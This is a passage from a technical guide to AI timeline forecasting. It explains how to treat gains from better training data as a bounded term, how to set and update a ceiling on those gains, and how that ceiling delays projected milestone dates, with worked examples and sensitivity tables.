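Source i starts in year tᵢ with initial growth gᵢ and ceiling aᵢ, and contributes nothing before then.

If the data term grows steadily at 0.31 OOM a year, a 10x source supplies 1 ÷ 0.31 ≈ 3.2 years of growth. Developers would have to open another 10x source every 3.2 years, or about three in a decade.

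| Size of each new source | Time between sources at 0.31 OOM a year |
|---|---|
| 2x | 1 year |
| 3x | 1.5 years |
| 10x | 3.2 years |
| 100x | 6.5 years |

Patel and Han measured a total gain of 12.0x from choosing better web text over six years. Keeping up 0.31 OOM a year would require another 12.0x gain every three and a half years.

Even if the sources arrive on time, growth will be uneven. If the gains from each 10x source slow from the start and a new source opens every 3.2 years, the growth rate rises to about 0.49 OOM a year when a source opens and falls to about 0.18 just before the next. The average is 0.31, but a forecaster who measures growth over a single year could get from about 0.21 to 0.42 OOM, up to about a third too low or too high. A low measurement might mean that data gains are running out, or only that the next source is late.

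Muennighoff and colleagues give a small example of combining sources. They found that developers could replace up to half of a model's English text with Python code, or repeat the text for up to about four epochs, without hurting its scores on language tasks. They suggest doing both, which stretches a corpus eightfold. Scores fell beyond either limit, and fell quickly in the case of code. The eightfold gain is in usable tokens, not in the compute multiplier, but the two limits combine in the same way.

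The next source of software progress may be new algorithms rather than better data. Millidge's examples in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* include a more efficient attention mechanism from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and a new optimiser called Muon. If such algorithms do take over from data, the total software rate might hold steady while the data term flattens. The forecaster should then raise the algorithm term and leave the ceiling on data unchanged, because raising the ceiling would count gains from algorithms as gains from data.

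### Combining the formulas

The division into bounded and recurring parts leads to a simple default:

log10 D = a × (1 − exp(−g₁ × t/a)) + g₂ × t

Here g₁ is the initial growth rate of the bounded part, and g₂ is the growth rate of the recurring part. With the illustrative split of 0.24 and 0.20 OOM a year and a 10x ceiling on the bounded part, better data adds 1.7 OOM over five years and 2.9 over ten. A fully steady term would add 2.2 OOM over five years and 4.4 over ten.

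A forecaster can check how much depends on this choice in two ways. The first is to replace the first term with the corrected capped formula and see whether the shape of the slowdown matters. The second is to divide the size of a plausible new data source, in OOMs, by g₂ to see how often developers must find one. If g₂ is 0.20 OOM a year, they need a new 10x source every five years.

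## Setting the ceiling and testing it against evidence

The default formula needs a ceiling for the bounded part of the data term. This ceiling is hard to estimate from the historical trend because very different ceilings produce almost the same growth for the first few years.

### Why past growth does not reveal the ceiling

Two forecasts that use the formula in which gains slow from the start could both begin at 0.31 OOM a year but have different ceilings, one of 10x and the other of 1,000x.

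| Years | Gain with a 10x ceiling | Gain with a 1,000x ceiling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.85x | 1.97x | 1.07 |
| 3 | 4.0x | 6.3x | 1.6 |
| 5 | 6.1x | 16x | 2.6 |
| 10 | 9.0x | 86x | 9.5 |

The ceilings differ by a factor of 100, but after a year the gains differ by 7%. The limit in the corrected capped formula has little effect until late, so with that formula the gains differ by about 3% after one year and 40% after three.

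In an experiment for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel and Han estimated the yearly gain from newer text at 1.51x, with a one-standard-deviation range of 1.45x to 1.57x. That range is narrow because it spreads the error over six years. For the whole period it runs from 9.3x to 15x, or about 0.10 OOM either way. If a comparison of next year's text collection with this year's has a similar error, that error will be more than three times the gap between the two ceilings after one year, which is 0.03 OOM (7%). After three years the gap is 0.19 OOM, or about two standard deviations.

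That comparison also assumes that the forecaster knows the starting rate. A term that starts at 0.35 OOM a year with a 10x ceiling gives the same first-year gain as one that starts at 0.31 with a 1,000x ceiling. Since plausible starting rates run from 0.14 to 0.5, one measured gain is compatible with almost any ceiling. A forecaster can learn much about the ceiling only from a change in the growth rate over several years, and the results for the seven collections in the experiment are too uneven to show one. The Pile, for example, did worse than the older OpenWebText.

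### From small experiments to frontier runs

The largest runs in that experiment used 10^19 FLOP. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites an estimate that the biggest pre-training runs at AI companies use around 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 50 million times more. A gain from better data could shrink or grow between those two scales.

Patel and Han expect the gain from better data to shrink as models grow. In a small model, junk takes up capacity needed for useful material, while a large model can absorb the junk and still learn the rest. Developers also train their best models on up to 100 times more tokens than would be most efficient for training, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. A strict filter leaves too little text to supply that many tokens, so they have to repeat it. Repetition seems to work less well at scale. According to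 *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), which covers models of 14 million to 600 million parameters, the benefit of training beyond a single pass falls as models grow and as they see more tokens per parameter.

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, tested how repetition affects models that match images to captions. They started with 128 million image-caption pairs and applied a popular filter that keeps about a tenth of them. When they trained on 128 million samples, the filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5%. Beyond about 450 million samples, the unfiltered pairs gave better results. By then the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times and was learning little from it. Goyal and colleagues warn that the reversal could come much later with a larger pool, so a forecaster shouldn't apply the figure of 35 repetitions to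 text.

Mohri and colleagues ran a similar test on language models. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it. Then they trained models of different sizes on each version for many passes and measured loss on three other text collections. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best when trained on the unfiltered sample. The smallest models, with 15 million parameters, showed no sign that they would ever do better with the unfiltered sample than with most of the filtered versions. Adding documents with their words in random order still lowered the final loss of the 330-million-parameter model in most cases.

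Larger samples needed more training before unfiltered text outperformed filtered text. A model with a billion parameters needed roughly one pass over 670 million tokens, three over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. Extrapolating to an archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate a crossover near 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times the compute of today's largest runs. The archive is more than four orders of magnitude larger than their samples, and they measured loss, which misses much of the gain from better text. They expect filtering to remain important while compute is scarce.

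Filtering kept its value over a narrower range in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), by a team that worked at Apple. The team ranked web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions and trained over 500 models with 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP. Across that range, their method needed about half the compute of strong existing filters, a multiplier of 1.8x to 2.8x. The best strictness changed, however. Keeping the top 3% of the text worked best at 10^20 FLOP, and keeping 30% looked best at 10^23. They fitted a simple rule, in which C is training compute:

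percentage of text to keep = 4 × 10^-5 × C^0.25

Extending this rule gives 100% at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below today's frontier. The team cautions that another curve might fit better as the percentage approaches 100.

The estimates that put the crossover at 4 × 10^25 and at 10^30 start from different data. The Apple team used collections that had already had basic cleaning, which removes most of the raw archive. The two results are compatible if developers should give up strict filtering at the lower crossover and basic cleaning only at the higher one.

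#### Why the gain might grow instead

Epoch AI raises the possibility that better data can also steepen the scaling curve. Suppose a model's error is proportional to C^b, where C is compute and b is −0.20 with ordinary data and −0.22 with better data. Matching the better data's error with ordinary data then takes compute proportional to C^1.1, so the compute multiplier from better data grows by 10^0.1, or 1.26x, for every tenfold increase in C. Goyal and colleagues mention an earlier finding that OpenAI's filtered image data had a steeper exponent than a public dataset.

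A forecaster can also express the shrinking gain from better data in orders of magnitude (OOM). At up to 10^22 FLOP, the Apple team's filter gave a 4.7x (0.67 OOM) gain over no further filtering. If that gain fell in a straight line to zero at 10^30 FLOP, it would shrink by 0.08 OOM for every tenfold increase in compute. This slope is only illustrative because its endpoints come from different filters and measures.

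Over the seven OOMs between 10^19 and 10^26 FLOP, these assumptions give very different results for the 12.0x gain from newer text:

- If the gain shrinks by 0.08 OOM per tenfold increase in compute, it is about 3x at 10^26.
- If the gain stays the same, it is 12x.
- If the gain grows by 0.1 OOM per tenfold increase, it is about 60x.

Scale also affects the growth rate. If training compute grows by 0.56 OOM a year, the shrinking case subtracts about 0.05 OOM a year from the data term, and the growing case adds about 0.06. None of the bounded formulas allows for the loss in the shrinking case, because they assume developers keep every gain they have made.

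All of this concerns text for pre-training, but practice tasks may well become more valuable with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds, and that small models level off at much lower performance than larger ones trained for longer. Forethought considers this suggestive but not conclusive.

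Small experiments can also mislead researchers about which gains depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues had treated the gain from mixture-of-experts models as a constant 2x, but Forethought cites two other studies in which the gain grows with compute. One put it at 7x at 10^22 FLOP, and the other at 20x at 10^20 FLOP. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts algorithms by whether their benefit depends on compute, but its estimates can't account for differences in training data. Forecasters would benefit from a similar classification of data sources.

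### Building a distribution over ceilings

Since the evidence is compatible with such different ceilings, a forecaster should use several, each with a probability:

1. Define the ceiling. Write down the data sources it covers, the start date, the yardstick and the scale of training.
2. Choose a few values that cover the plausible range, and give a reason for each.
3. Assign probabilities that add up to 100%.
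4. Run the forecast once for each ceiling, and combine the results at the end.

Here is an example with a starting rate of 0.31 OOM a year. The probabilities are illustrative.

| Ceiling | Probability | Reason | Gain after five years (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 25% | Developers already filter well, and the gain shrinks with scale | 0.30 |
| 10x | 40% | One more gain about as large as the one since 2019 | 0.79 |
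| 100x | 25% | Two more gains of that size | 1.08 |
| 1,000x | 10% | Better data steepens the scaling curve | 1.21 |

The probability-weighted gain after five years is 0.78 OOM, or about 6x. Running the forecast once with an average ceiling overestimates this gain. Averaging the four multipliers gives a ceiling of about 130x, more than three-quarters of it from the least likely row, and a five-year gain of 1.10 OOM. Averaging the ceilings in OOMs gives a gain of 0.90 OOM, which is closer but still too high. The five-year gain rises more slowly as the ceiling goes up, so high ceilings raise the average ceiling more than the average gain.

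The starting rate is uncertain too, and a forecaster should choose it together with the ceiling, because a fast start with a low ceiling can explain the same recent gain as a slower start with a high one. If the model draws the two independently, it will include combinations that don't match the recent gain.

#### Recording the judgment

The probabilities are judgments, so readers need to know the reasons for them. Ho candidly says that his guess at software progress for Epoch AI might change from day to day. A ceiling needs a fuller record than that, because readers can't check it against a trend. The record should include the definition from step 1, the reason for each value, the date, and the observations that would change the probabilities. It's best to write it before running the forecast, so that a surprising final date doesn't tempt the forecaster to adjust the ceilings.

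Forecasters can update such a record by multiplying each ceiling's probability by how likely the new measurement would be if that ceiling were the true one, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. Suppose the starting rate really is 0.31, and each measurement of the total gain since the start date has a standard deviation of 0.10 OOM. The table shows how the probabilities would change after a measured gain of 0.28 OOM in the first year, or after a measured total of 0.75 OOM at the end of the third.

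| Ceiling | At the start | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 25% | 19% | under 1% |
| 10x | 40% | 43% | 29% |
| 100x | 25% | 27% | 52% |
| 1,000x | 10% | 11% | 18% |

One year of evidence hardly changes anything. Three years of evidence rule out the lowest ceiling but leave a good deal of doubt about the other three ceilings.

### Observations that would favour a low or high ceiling

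| Observation | Favours a low ceiling | Favours a high ceiling | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from each year's new text collections, with recipe and compute fixed | Gains shrink for several years | Gains hold up, including at larger scales | Limits of public text from limits of developers' private data |
| Benchmark scores compared with loss on fixed text | Scores stop rising faster than loss predicts | Scores keep rising faster | Better pre-training text from post-training, or from tuning to the tests |
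| Capability growth while training compute is flat | Progress slows sharply | Progress continues | Better data from new algorithms that work at any scale |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Growth slows although compute keeps growing | Growth continues | Better data from other software gains |

Testing new text collections with a fixed training recipe gives the most direct evidence, because only the text changes. Researchers should repeat the test at several compute budgets. A gain of 1.5x at 10^19 FLOP that falls to 1.2x at 10^22 would suggest a lower ceiling at the frontier, even if every new collection beats the last one at small scale. Many large-scale tests cover only one budget. For example, *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained several sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model on 172 billion tokens, and filtered text beat randomly chosen text on eight common tasks. That confirms that filtering still helps,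 but a single token budget can't show a trend.

The choice of benchmarks matters as much as the scale. In the Apple team's experiments, the gain over no filtering ranged from 1.8x on a test of language understanding to 10.4x on easy science questions. Compared with a standard filter, choosing text to match ten benchmarks raised the average score on those ten from 64.8 to 66.5, but lowered the score on 39 other benchmarks from 46.3 to 44.2. A forecaster who looked only at the first ten would mistake better targeting for better data. The test should therefore include benchmarks that nobody used to choose the text.

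Comparing benchmark scores with loss has a similar weakness, because practice tasks and tuning to popular tests also raise scores without improving loss. If scores stopped improving faster than loss, that would be a warning sign, but it could also mean that scores were already close to the maximum.

When training compute stays flat for a year, transformers and other scale-dependent algorithms can't contribute much to progress, because their gains depend on growth in compute. Ho therefore attributes progress in such a year mainly to better data. However, developers could also have found algorithms that help at any scale, or moved compute from pre-training to post-training without changing the total.

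The Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale, is the broadest of these signs and the least specific. With training compute growing 3.6x a year and software 6x, effective compute grows by 1.34 OOM a year. If the index rises in proportion to effective compute measured in OOMs, halving growth in the data term from 0.31 to 0.155 OOM a year would slow the index's rise by only 12%. With a 10x ceiling, that halving takes about two years. A fall in compute growth from 3.6x to 2.5x a year would have about the same effect. If data gains stopped entirely, the index's rise would slow by less than a quarter.

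Gains from a new source can also hide a slowdown in an old one. Epoch AI compared several curves by how well each predicted data not used to fit it. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures, including the index, and links this acceleration to reasoning models. Gains from filtering web text could have levelled off during the same period without visibly affecting the index.

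### S-curves fitted to capability trends

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) looked for a limit in the capability trend itself. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, they fitted a logistic S-curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, using figures from METR, which had found exponential growth. The fitted curve has its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, on 6 June 2025. A logistic curve is at half its final height at that point, so the fit implies that time horizons could at most double afterwards.

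The fit depends heavily on a few recent models. Ge and colleagues minimised the error in the time horizon itself, so an error of half an hour on a new model counts far more than an error of half a minute on an old one. METR fitted the logarithm of the time horizon instead. The S-curve also has one more parameter than the exponential, and Ge and colleagues tested it only on the data they had used to fit it. They acknowledge these limits and write that data alone can't rule out either curve. *Position*, a conference version of the paper, makes the firmer claim in its title that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially.

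Their second model is closer to a forecast with a separate data term. It multiplies two S-curves, one for an AI system's basic ability and one for reasoning, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. They prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, then at a slowly falling rate, and flattens after the last inflection point. Growth therefore continues only if someone finds another improvement as large as reasoning. A steady data term similarly needs a series of new sources.

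METR kept adding models to its chart until May 2026. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and still describe the increase as exponential. That counts against the single S-curve, which should have been flattening by then. It doesn't test the two-part model, because that model's forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, since nothing can grow forever. An epidemic, for example, slows once it runs out of people to infect. But a forecaster can know that growth must end without knowing when. Gains from better data must also have a limit for any fixed archive, but that limit could be 2x or 100x.

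The choice of measure can also create or hide a change in the trend. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard METR's 228 tasks are for AI systems and compared this with how long the tasks take people. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, the difficulty for AI barely rises with the length of the task. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that improved at a constant pace would move quickly through the easy stretch and then appear to slow down, even if its training data were improving as fast as ever. One of the main developers of the time-horizon measure, writing for METR (2026), also thinks that many people overstate its precision. A forecaster who sees such a slowdown should check whether it also appears on other measures before lowering the ceiling on gains from better data.

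## Calculating the shift in a projected date

With a growth rate, a ceiling and a formula, a forecaster can work out when a milestone arrives if data gains are steady and when it arrives if they are bounded. The difference is the shift in the projected date. All the inputs in this example are illustrative:

- Training compute grows 3.6x a year, or 0.556 OOM.
- Software improves 3.0x a year, or 0.477 OOM.
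- Better data supplies 65% of the software gain, or 0.310 OOM a year. Algorithms and everything else supply the other 0.167.
- The milestone gap is 6 OOM.
- Better data can give at most another 10x (1 OOM), and its gains slow from the start.

The 65% share comes from Patel and Han's experiment for the Dwarkesh Podcast. Applying it to the 3.0x rate is a shortcut, because that rate mostly leaves out data gains. The result is still a useful baseline, because many people treat 3.0x as the rate for all software and the resulting data term of 0.31 is near the middle of the plausible range.

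### One forecast from start to finish

Growth from everything except data is 0.556 + 0.167 = 0.723 OOM a year. A steady data term raises this to 1.033, so the milestone arrives after 6 ÷ 1.033 = 5.8 years.

With the 10x ceiling, the arrival time t has to satisfy this equation:

0.723 × t + 1 × (1 − exp(−0.310 × t)) = 6

You can't find t by simple rearrangement, but you can find it by trial and error or with a spreadsheet's goal-seek function. Seven years gives 5.95 OOM, slightly too little, and 7.1 years gives 6.02, slightly too much. The answer is 7.07 years.

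In the extreme case, data gains stop today and the milestone arrives after 6 ÷ 0.723 = 8.3 years. If the forecast starts in January 2027, the three dates are late 2032, early 2034 and spring 2035.

The table shows how the steady and bounded forecasts separate, in OOMs gained since the start date:

| Years | Everything except data | Steady data | Data with a 10x ceiling | Total, steady | Total, bounded |
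|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.45 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 2.07 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 2.89 | 1.24 | 0.71 | 4.13 | 3.60 |
| 6 | 4.34 | 1.86 | 0.84 | 6.20 | 5.18 |
| 8 | 5.79 | 2.48 | 0.92 | 8.27 | 6.70 |

The totals differ by 0.16 OOM after two years, which is about two months of growth, and by one OOM after six years.

### A rule for the delay

Both forecasts have to close the same gap. Call growth without data n, the steady date T and the bounded date T′. Then:

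n × T + steady data gain by T = n × T′ + bounded data gain by T′

Rearranging gives the delay:

delay = (steady data gain by the old date − bounded data gain by the new date) ÷ growth without data

In the example, data gains add 0.310 × 5.81 = 1.80 OOM by the old date if they are steady, and 0.89 OOM by the new date if they are bounded. Compute and algorithms have to make up the difference of 0.91 OOM. They add 0.723 OOM a year, so the projected date is about 1.3 years later.

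The rule also gives the worst case. If data adds nothing more, the whole 1.80 OOM is missing and the delay is 2.5 years. As a fraction of the time originally forecast, the worst-case delay is the data term divided by the growth from everything else, here 0.310 ÷ 0.723, or 43%. If the worst-case delay is too small to affect any decision, there is little point in arguing about the ceiling.

For milestones far enough away that data gains are nearly exhausted, another shortcut is to subtract the ceiling from the gap and divide by the growth without data: (6 − 1) ÷ 0.723 = 6.9 years. The result is always slightly too early because it assumes that developers have collected the entire 10x gain from data.

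### Changing one input at a time

Each row below changes one thing about the baseline. The delays come from unrounded dates, so a few differ by 0.1 from the gap between the printed dates.

| Change | Steady (years) | 10x ceiling (years) | Delay (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 5.8 | 7.1 | 1.3 |
| Gap of 3 OOM | 2.9 | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| Gap of 9 OOM | 8.7 | 11.1 | 2.4 |
| Compute grows 2.5x a year | 6.9 | 9.0 | 2.1 |
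| Compute grows 1.5x a year | 9.2 | 14.6 | 5.4 |
| Software improves 10x a year, same data share | 3.9 | 5.5 | 1.7 |
| Software improves 6x a year, same data share | 4.5 | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| 3.0x excludes data, which adds 1.51x a year | 4.9 | 5.2 | 0.3 |
| Ceiling of 3x instead of 10x | 5.8 | 7.6 | 1.8 |
| Ceiling of 100x instead of 10x | 5.8 | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| Capped formula instead of slowing from the start | 5.8 | 6.9 | 1.1 |
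| Part of the data term recurs | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.4 |

#### Distance

For a milestone 3 OOM away, the ceiling delays the date by about four months, far less than the uncertainty in any of the inputs. Once data gains are nearly exhausted, each further OOM adds about five months to the delay, because gaining one OOM takes 1.38 years without data gains and 0.97 years with steady ones.

Whitfill and colleagues found the same pattern when they studied a slowdown in compute, using OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The projected date when AI systems can complete month-long tasks half the time moved from 2029 to 2033. At an 80% success rate, which models reach later, the delay was seven years. Milestones projected before the slowdown hardly move, but those well after it move more because most of the remaining progress toward them happens at the slower rate.

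#### Compute growth

Compute growth has the largest effect in the table. If it falls to 1.5x a year, the steady date moves from 5.8 to 9.2 years, and the ceiling adds another 5.4 years. The delay rule divides by growth without data, which falls from 0.723 to 0.343 OOM a year, so each missing OOM of data takes almost three years to replace.

Growth in training compute will probably slow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer to plan and build, and that investors who are unsure of their returns will scale up in steps, checking the results each time. Epoch AI also finds that training runs have lengthened by about 1.4x a year since 2020 and that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, a limit developers could reach around 2027. Without longer runs, compute growth would fall from 3.6x to about 2.6x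 a year. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, but according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5x a year since 2024. If compute grows at 2.5x, the ceiling delays the projected date by 2.1 years instead of 1.3.

An immediate fall in compute growth to 1.5x a year is a sharper slowdown than most forecasters assume. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) models compute growth as 2.6x a year until 2029 and 2x in 2030, declining to 1.25x by 2058. Suppose instead that compute grows 3.6x a year for three years and 1.5x a year after that. The projected date is then 7.4 years away if data gains are steady and 11.3 years away if they are bounded, so the ceiling still delays it by 3.9 years. A forecaster who uses today's compute growth for the whole period will therefore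 project too early a date and understate the effect of the ceiling.

These rows also keep software progress at the same rate when compute growth slows. If the two slow in proportion, as they do in Whitfill and colleagues' model, total growth in the 1.5x row falls to 0.327 OOM a year. The steady forecast becomes 18.3 years, and the forecast with the 10x ceiling becomes 22.3 years. Both are much later than in the table, but the ceiling adds a shorter delay (4.0 years instead of 5.4) because the steady forecast already includes slower data gains.

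#### Accounting

The three ways of treating the software rate give different answers. The baseline splits the 3.0x rate, while a better method adds Patel and Han's measured 1.51x a year on top of it. This brings the steady date forward to 4.9 years and cuts the delay to about three months. Data gains start at only 0.18 OOM a year in this version, so after five years developers have collected about 0.6 of the available OOM, and the ceiling has only begun to slow further gains.

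An equally legitimate method starts from the benchmark-based rate of 6x, which already includes data gains, and applies the 65% share to that. The steady date is then 4.5 years away, close to the earlier 4.9, but the delay is 1.6 years instead of 0.3. The delay is longer because the data term is almost three times as large, so bounding it removes more progress. Reporting only the steady date would make the two methods appear to nearly agree.

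The rows with faster software also implicitly assume that the milestone gap stays at 6 OOM. That is reasonable if the forecaster estimated the gap independently, for example by comparing AI training with the human brain. But the AI Futures Project sets its compute requirement by extrapolating the trend in METR's time horizons. In such a forecast, the gap depends on how fast effective compute grows while the trend continues.

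Suppose the capability trend implies that the milestone is 5.8 years away at the current pace. If software improves 10x a year, effective compute grows 1.556 OOM a year, so the gap must be 5.8 × 1.556 = 9.0 OOM. The steady date stays at 5.8 years, but the bounded date moves to 8.9 years, and the delay from the ceiling grows from 1.3 years to 3.1. Because faster software progress doesn't bring either date forward here, a forecaster needs to know how the gap was estimated before changing the software rate.

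#### The ceiling and the shape of the curve

Raising the ceiling from 3x to 100x brings the date forward from 7.6 to 6.5 years. The four ceilings suggested earlier (2x, 10x, 100x and 1,000x) give dates of 7.9, 7.1, 6.5 and 6.3 years. Weighting these dates by the earlier illustrative probabilities gives an average of 7.1 years, the same as for the 10x ceiling alone. The match is partly luck, but it suggests that a single middling ceiling is good enough for a first calculation.

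The shape of the curve affects the date even less. The capped formula, which holds growth steady until close to the ceiling, gives 6.9 years instead of 7.1. Rounding Ho and colleagues' 2.8x a year to 3x moves the date projected from steady gains by about two months, slightly more than the choice between the two formulas does. With a high ceiling, developers are still on the early part of the curve when they reach the milestone. The shape then has more effect, but the ceiling causes little delay.

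Whether some of the data gains recur matters more than how the bounded ones level off. The last row splits the data term in roughly the same proportions as the earlier illustration, with 0.17 OOM a year bounded and 0.14 recurring, and the delay falls from 1.3 years to 0.4. A forecaster with limited time for the data term should work on compute growth, the accounting and this split before comparing curves.

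#### What changing one input misses

Testing assumptions one at a time can make a forecast look more robust than it is. In the example, the ceiling alone adds 1.3 years and slow compute growth alone adds 3.4, but together they add 8.8 years, more than the 4.7-year sum.

METR's note has a similar result. Its simple model of automated AI research has eight parameters, and the author varied each in turn while drawing the others at random from their ranges. The two that moved the median date most were how quickly further software gains become harder to find and how much more efficient AI has to get before it can automate a larger share of the work. An extreme value of just one of these did not push the median past 2036, except at the slowest rates of automation, but unfavourable values of both would. A sensitivity table should therefore include at least one row that changes the two inputs with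 the largest effects together.

### From one date to a distribution

So far, every input has been a single number. The milestone gap is probably the least certain of them, and a range of gaps gives a range of dates. The chance that the milestone has arrived by year t is the chance that the gap is smaller than the growth by then.

Suppose the median gap is 6 OOM, with one chance in ten that it is below 3 and one in ten that it is above 12. (The calculation uses a lognormal distribution, in which half the median is as likely as double the median.) Suppose also that the forecaster gives equal weight to steady data gains and to a 10x ceiling. The combined forecast is a mixture, and the chance of arrival by any year is the weighted average of the chances in the two cases:

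chance by year t = 0.5 × chance if steady + 0.5 × chance if bounded

The results, in years from the start date, are:

| Case | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Chance of waiting over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady data gains | 2.9 | 5.8 | 11.6 | 16% |
| 10x ceiling | 3.3 | 7.1 | 15.2 | 28% |
| Equal mixture | 3.1 | 6.4 | 13.5 | 22% |

Moving from the steady case to the mixture changes the early end by about two months, the median by about seven months and the late end by almost two years. The late end changes most because it consists of the runs with the largest gaps.

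A possible slowdown in compute stretches the late end much further. Suppose there is a 30% chance that compute grows only 1.5x a year:

| Case, with a 30% chance of slow compute growth | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Steady data gains | 6.6 | 14.1 |
| 10x ceiling | 8.6 | 21.7 |
| Equal mixture | 7.5 | 17.9 |

The ceiling now adds 7.6 years at the late end, about twice as much as when compute growth is certain to continue. The AI Futures Project described the general effect in a reply to a reader, saying that compute and human labour grow more slowly the further out one projects, so the same uncertainty spreads over more years in the late tail.

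#### Why the median is not enough

Treating data gains as bounded rather than steady moves the median date later by about seven months and raises the chance of waiting more than ten years from 16% to 22%. The change in the median is a fair guide for a person planning for the most likely period. The chance of a long wait is more useful to a person asking how long a pension fund, a research programme or a law might have to cope with AI that falls short of the milestone.

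Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues more generally against quoting a single year. It uses the example of Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo considers 2028 the most likely single year, but gives only a 27% chance that such AI arrives by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. The essay argues that most people who hear "four years" will take it to mean between three and five.

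Other published forecasts are equally lopsided. In the post that introduced the AI Futures Project's model, the project's Eli Lifland put the 10th percentile of his own timeline at mid-2027, the median at mid-2032 and the 90th percentile at 2085. He set his median about a year and a half later than the model's, mainly to allow for unknown errors in the model and for possible data bottlenecks, which it doesn't represent. He guesses that including data in the model would lengthen timelines "a bit".

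Medians also change for reasons unrelated to data. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. That shift is about as large as the delay from a 10x ceiling in the worked example, so readers can't tell from a single change in a published median whether the forecaster changed their mind about data.

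The weights in the mixture deserve as much scrutiny as the ceiling, because giving steady gains a weight of 100% is also a judgment. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, thought Cotra's 2020 forecast was overconfident because it used single values for inputs such as algorithmic progress instead of distributions that change over time. Cotra let readers adjust the inputs, but her forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median.

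### Mistakes that show up at this step

A common mistake is to split the software rate in multiples instead of OOMs. Taking 65% of 3.0x gives 1.95x for data, and the remaining 35% gives 1.05x for everything else. Those multiply to only about 2.0x, so a third of the software growth is lost, and the "steady" date moves from 5.8 years to 6.9 even with no ceiling applied. Running the new model with a steady data term first will catch this, because it should reproduce the original forecast exactly. If it doesn't, the split is wrong.

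Another mistake is to divide by the wrong growth rate. At the old date of 5.8 years, the bounded forecast is 0.97 OOM short of the milestone. Dividing that by the full 1.033 OOM a year gives a delay of 0.9 years, which is too short because it assumes that data keeps contributing at the old rate during the delay. Dividing by 0.723, the rate for compute and algorithms alone, gives 1.3 years, which is slightly too long. A forecaster can check the new date by adding up the three contributions. After 7.07 years, compute has added 3.93 OOM, algorithms 1.18 and data 0.89, which total the 6.00 needed to reach the milestone.

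Mismatched start dates cause larger errors. A forecaster may compare a compute requirement expressed in 2022 software with the raw FLOP of a model trained in 2026. This ignores four years of software progress, or 1.9 OOM at the baseline rate, and makes the projected date about 1.8 years too late. The same mistake can affect the ceiling. If the total gain is 100x counted from 2019 and developers have already achieved 12x, only about 8x remains. Every gain in the forecast should equal 1x on the start date, and the gap should be measured from the best AI model that exists on that date.

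In simulations with a bounded data term and slow compute growth, some runs may not reach the milestone within the period covered. Dropping those runs would make the bound appear to have almost no effect on the date, since it affects late runs most. Epoch AI did something similar in its Direct Approach model. Until January 2024, it scaled the distribution so that the probabilities up to 2100 added up to 100%, which meant that the published chart showed the date on the condition that transformative AI arrived this century. After the correction, the model gave a 91% chance by 2100 and a 90th percentile of 2084. A forecaster should report the share of runs that don't reach the milestone, and give percentiles instead of an average date, which is undefined when some runs have no date.

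Epoch AI's list of corrections includes two other errors that a median would not reveal. One bug gave extremely low compute requirements in a small percentage of simulations. Another sometimes made two consecutive runs with the same settings return identical results, so repeating a run did not test its random error. Inspecting the ten earliest and ten latest simulations by hand will usually expose the first bug. To check for the second, the model can be run twice with different random seeds, which should give slightly different results. If the late percentiles differ between those runs by more than the delay under study, each run needs more simulations.

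## Adding a bounded data term to published forecasts

A forecaster can usually add a bounded data term to someone else's forecast without rebuilding it. The main task is to find where the forecast already counts gains from better data and whether anything in it slows those gains. The table shows both for several well-known forecasts. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI systems take over AI research and reach superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) during 2027. Forethought's 2025 paper covers only the period after AI systems have taken over AI research.

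| Forecast | How software improves | Where data sits | Limit on gains | Effect of a bounded data term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | About 1.3x a year | No separate term | On total algorithmic gains | Later date |
| Davidson, 2023, and Epoch AI's GATE | Research effort, with diminishing returns | Inside software efficiency | None specific to data | Later date, slower automation |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Research effort, without diminishing returns | Inside software efficiency | None specific to data | Later date |
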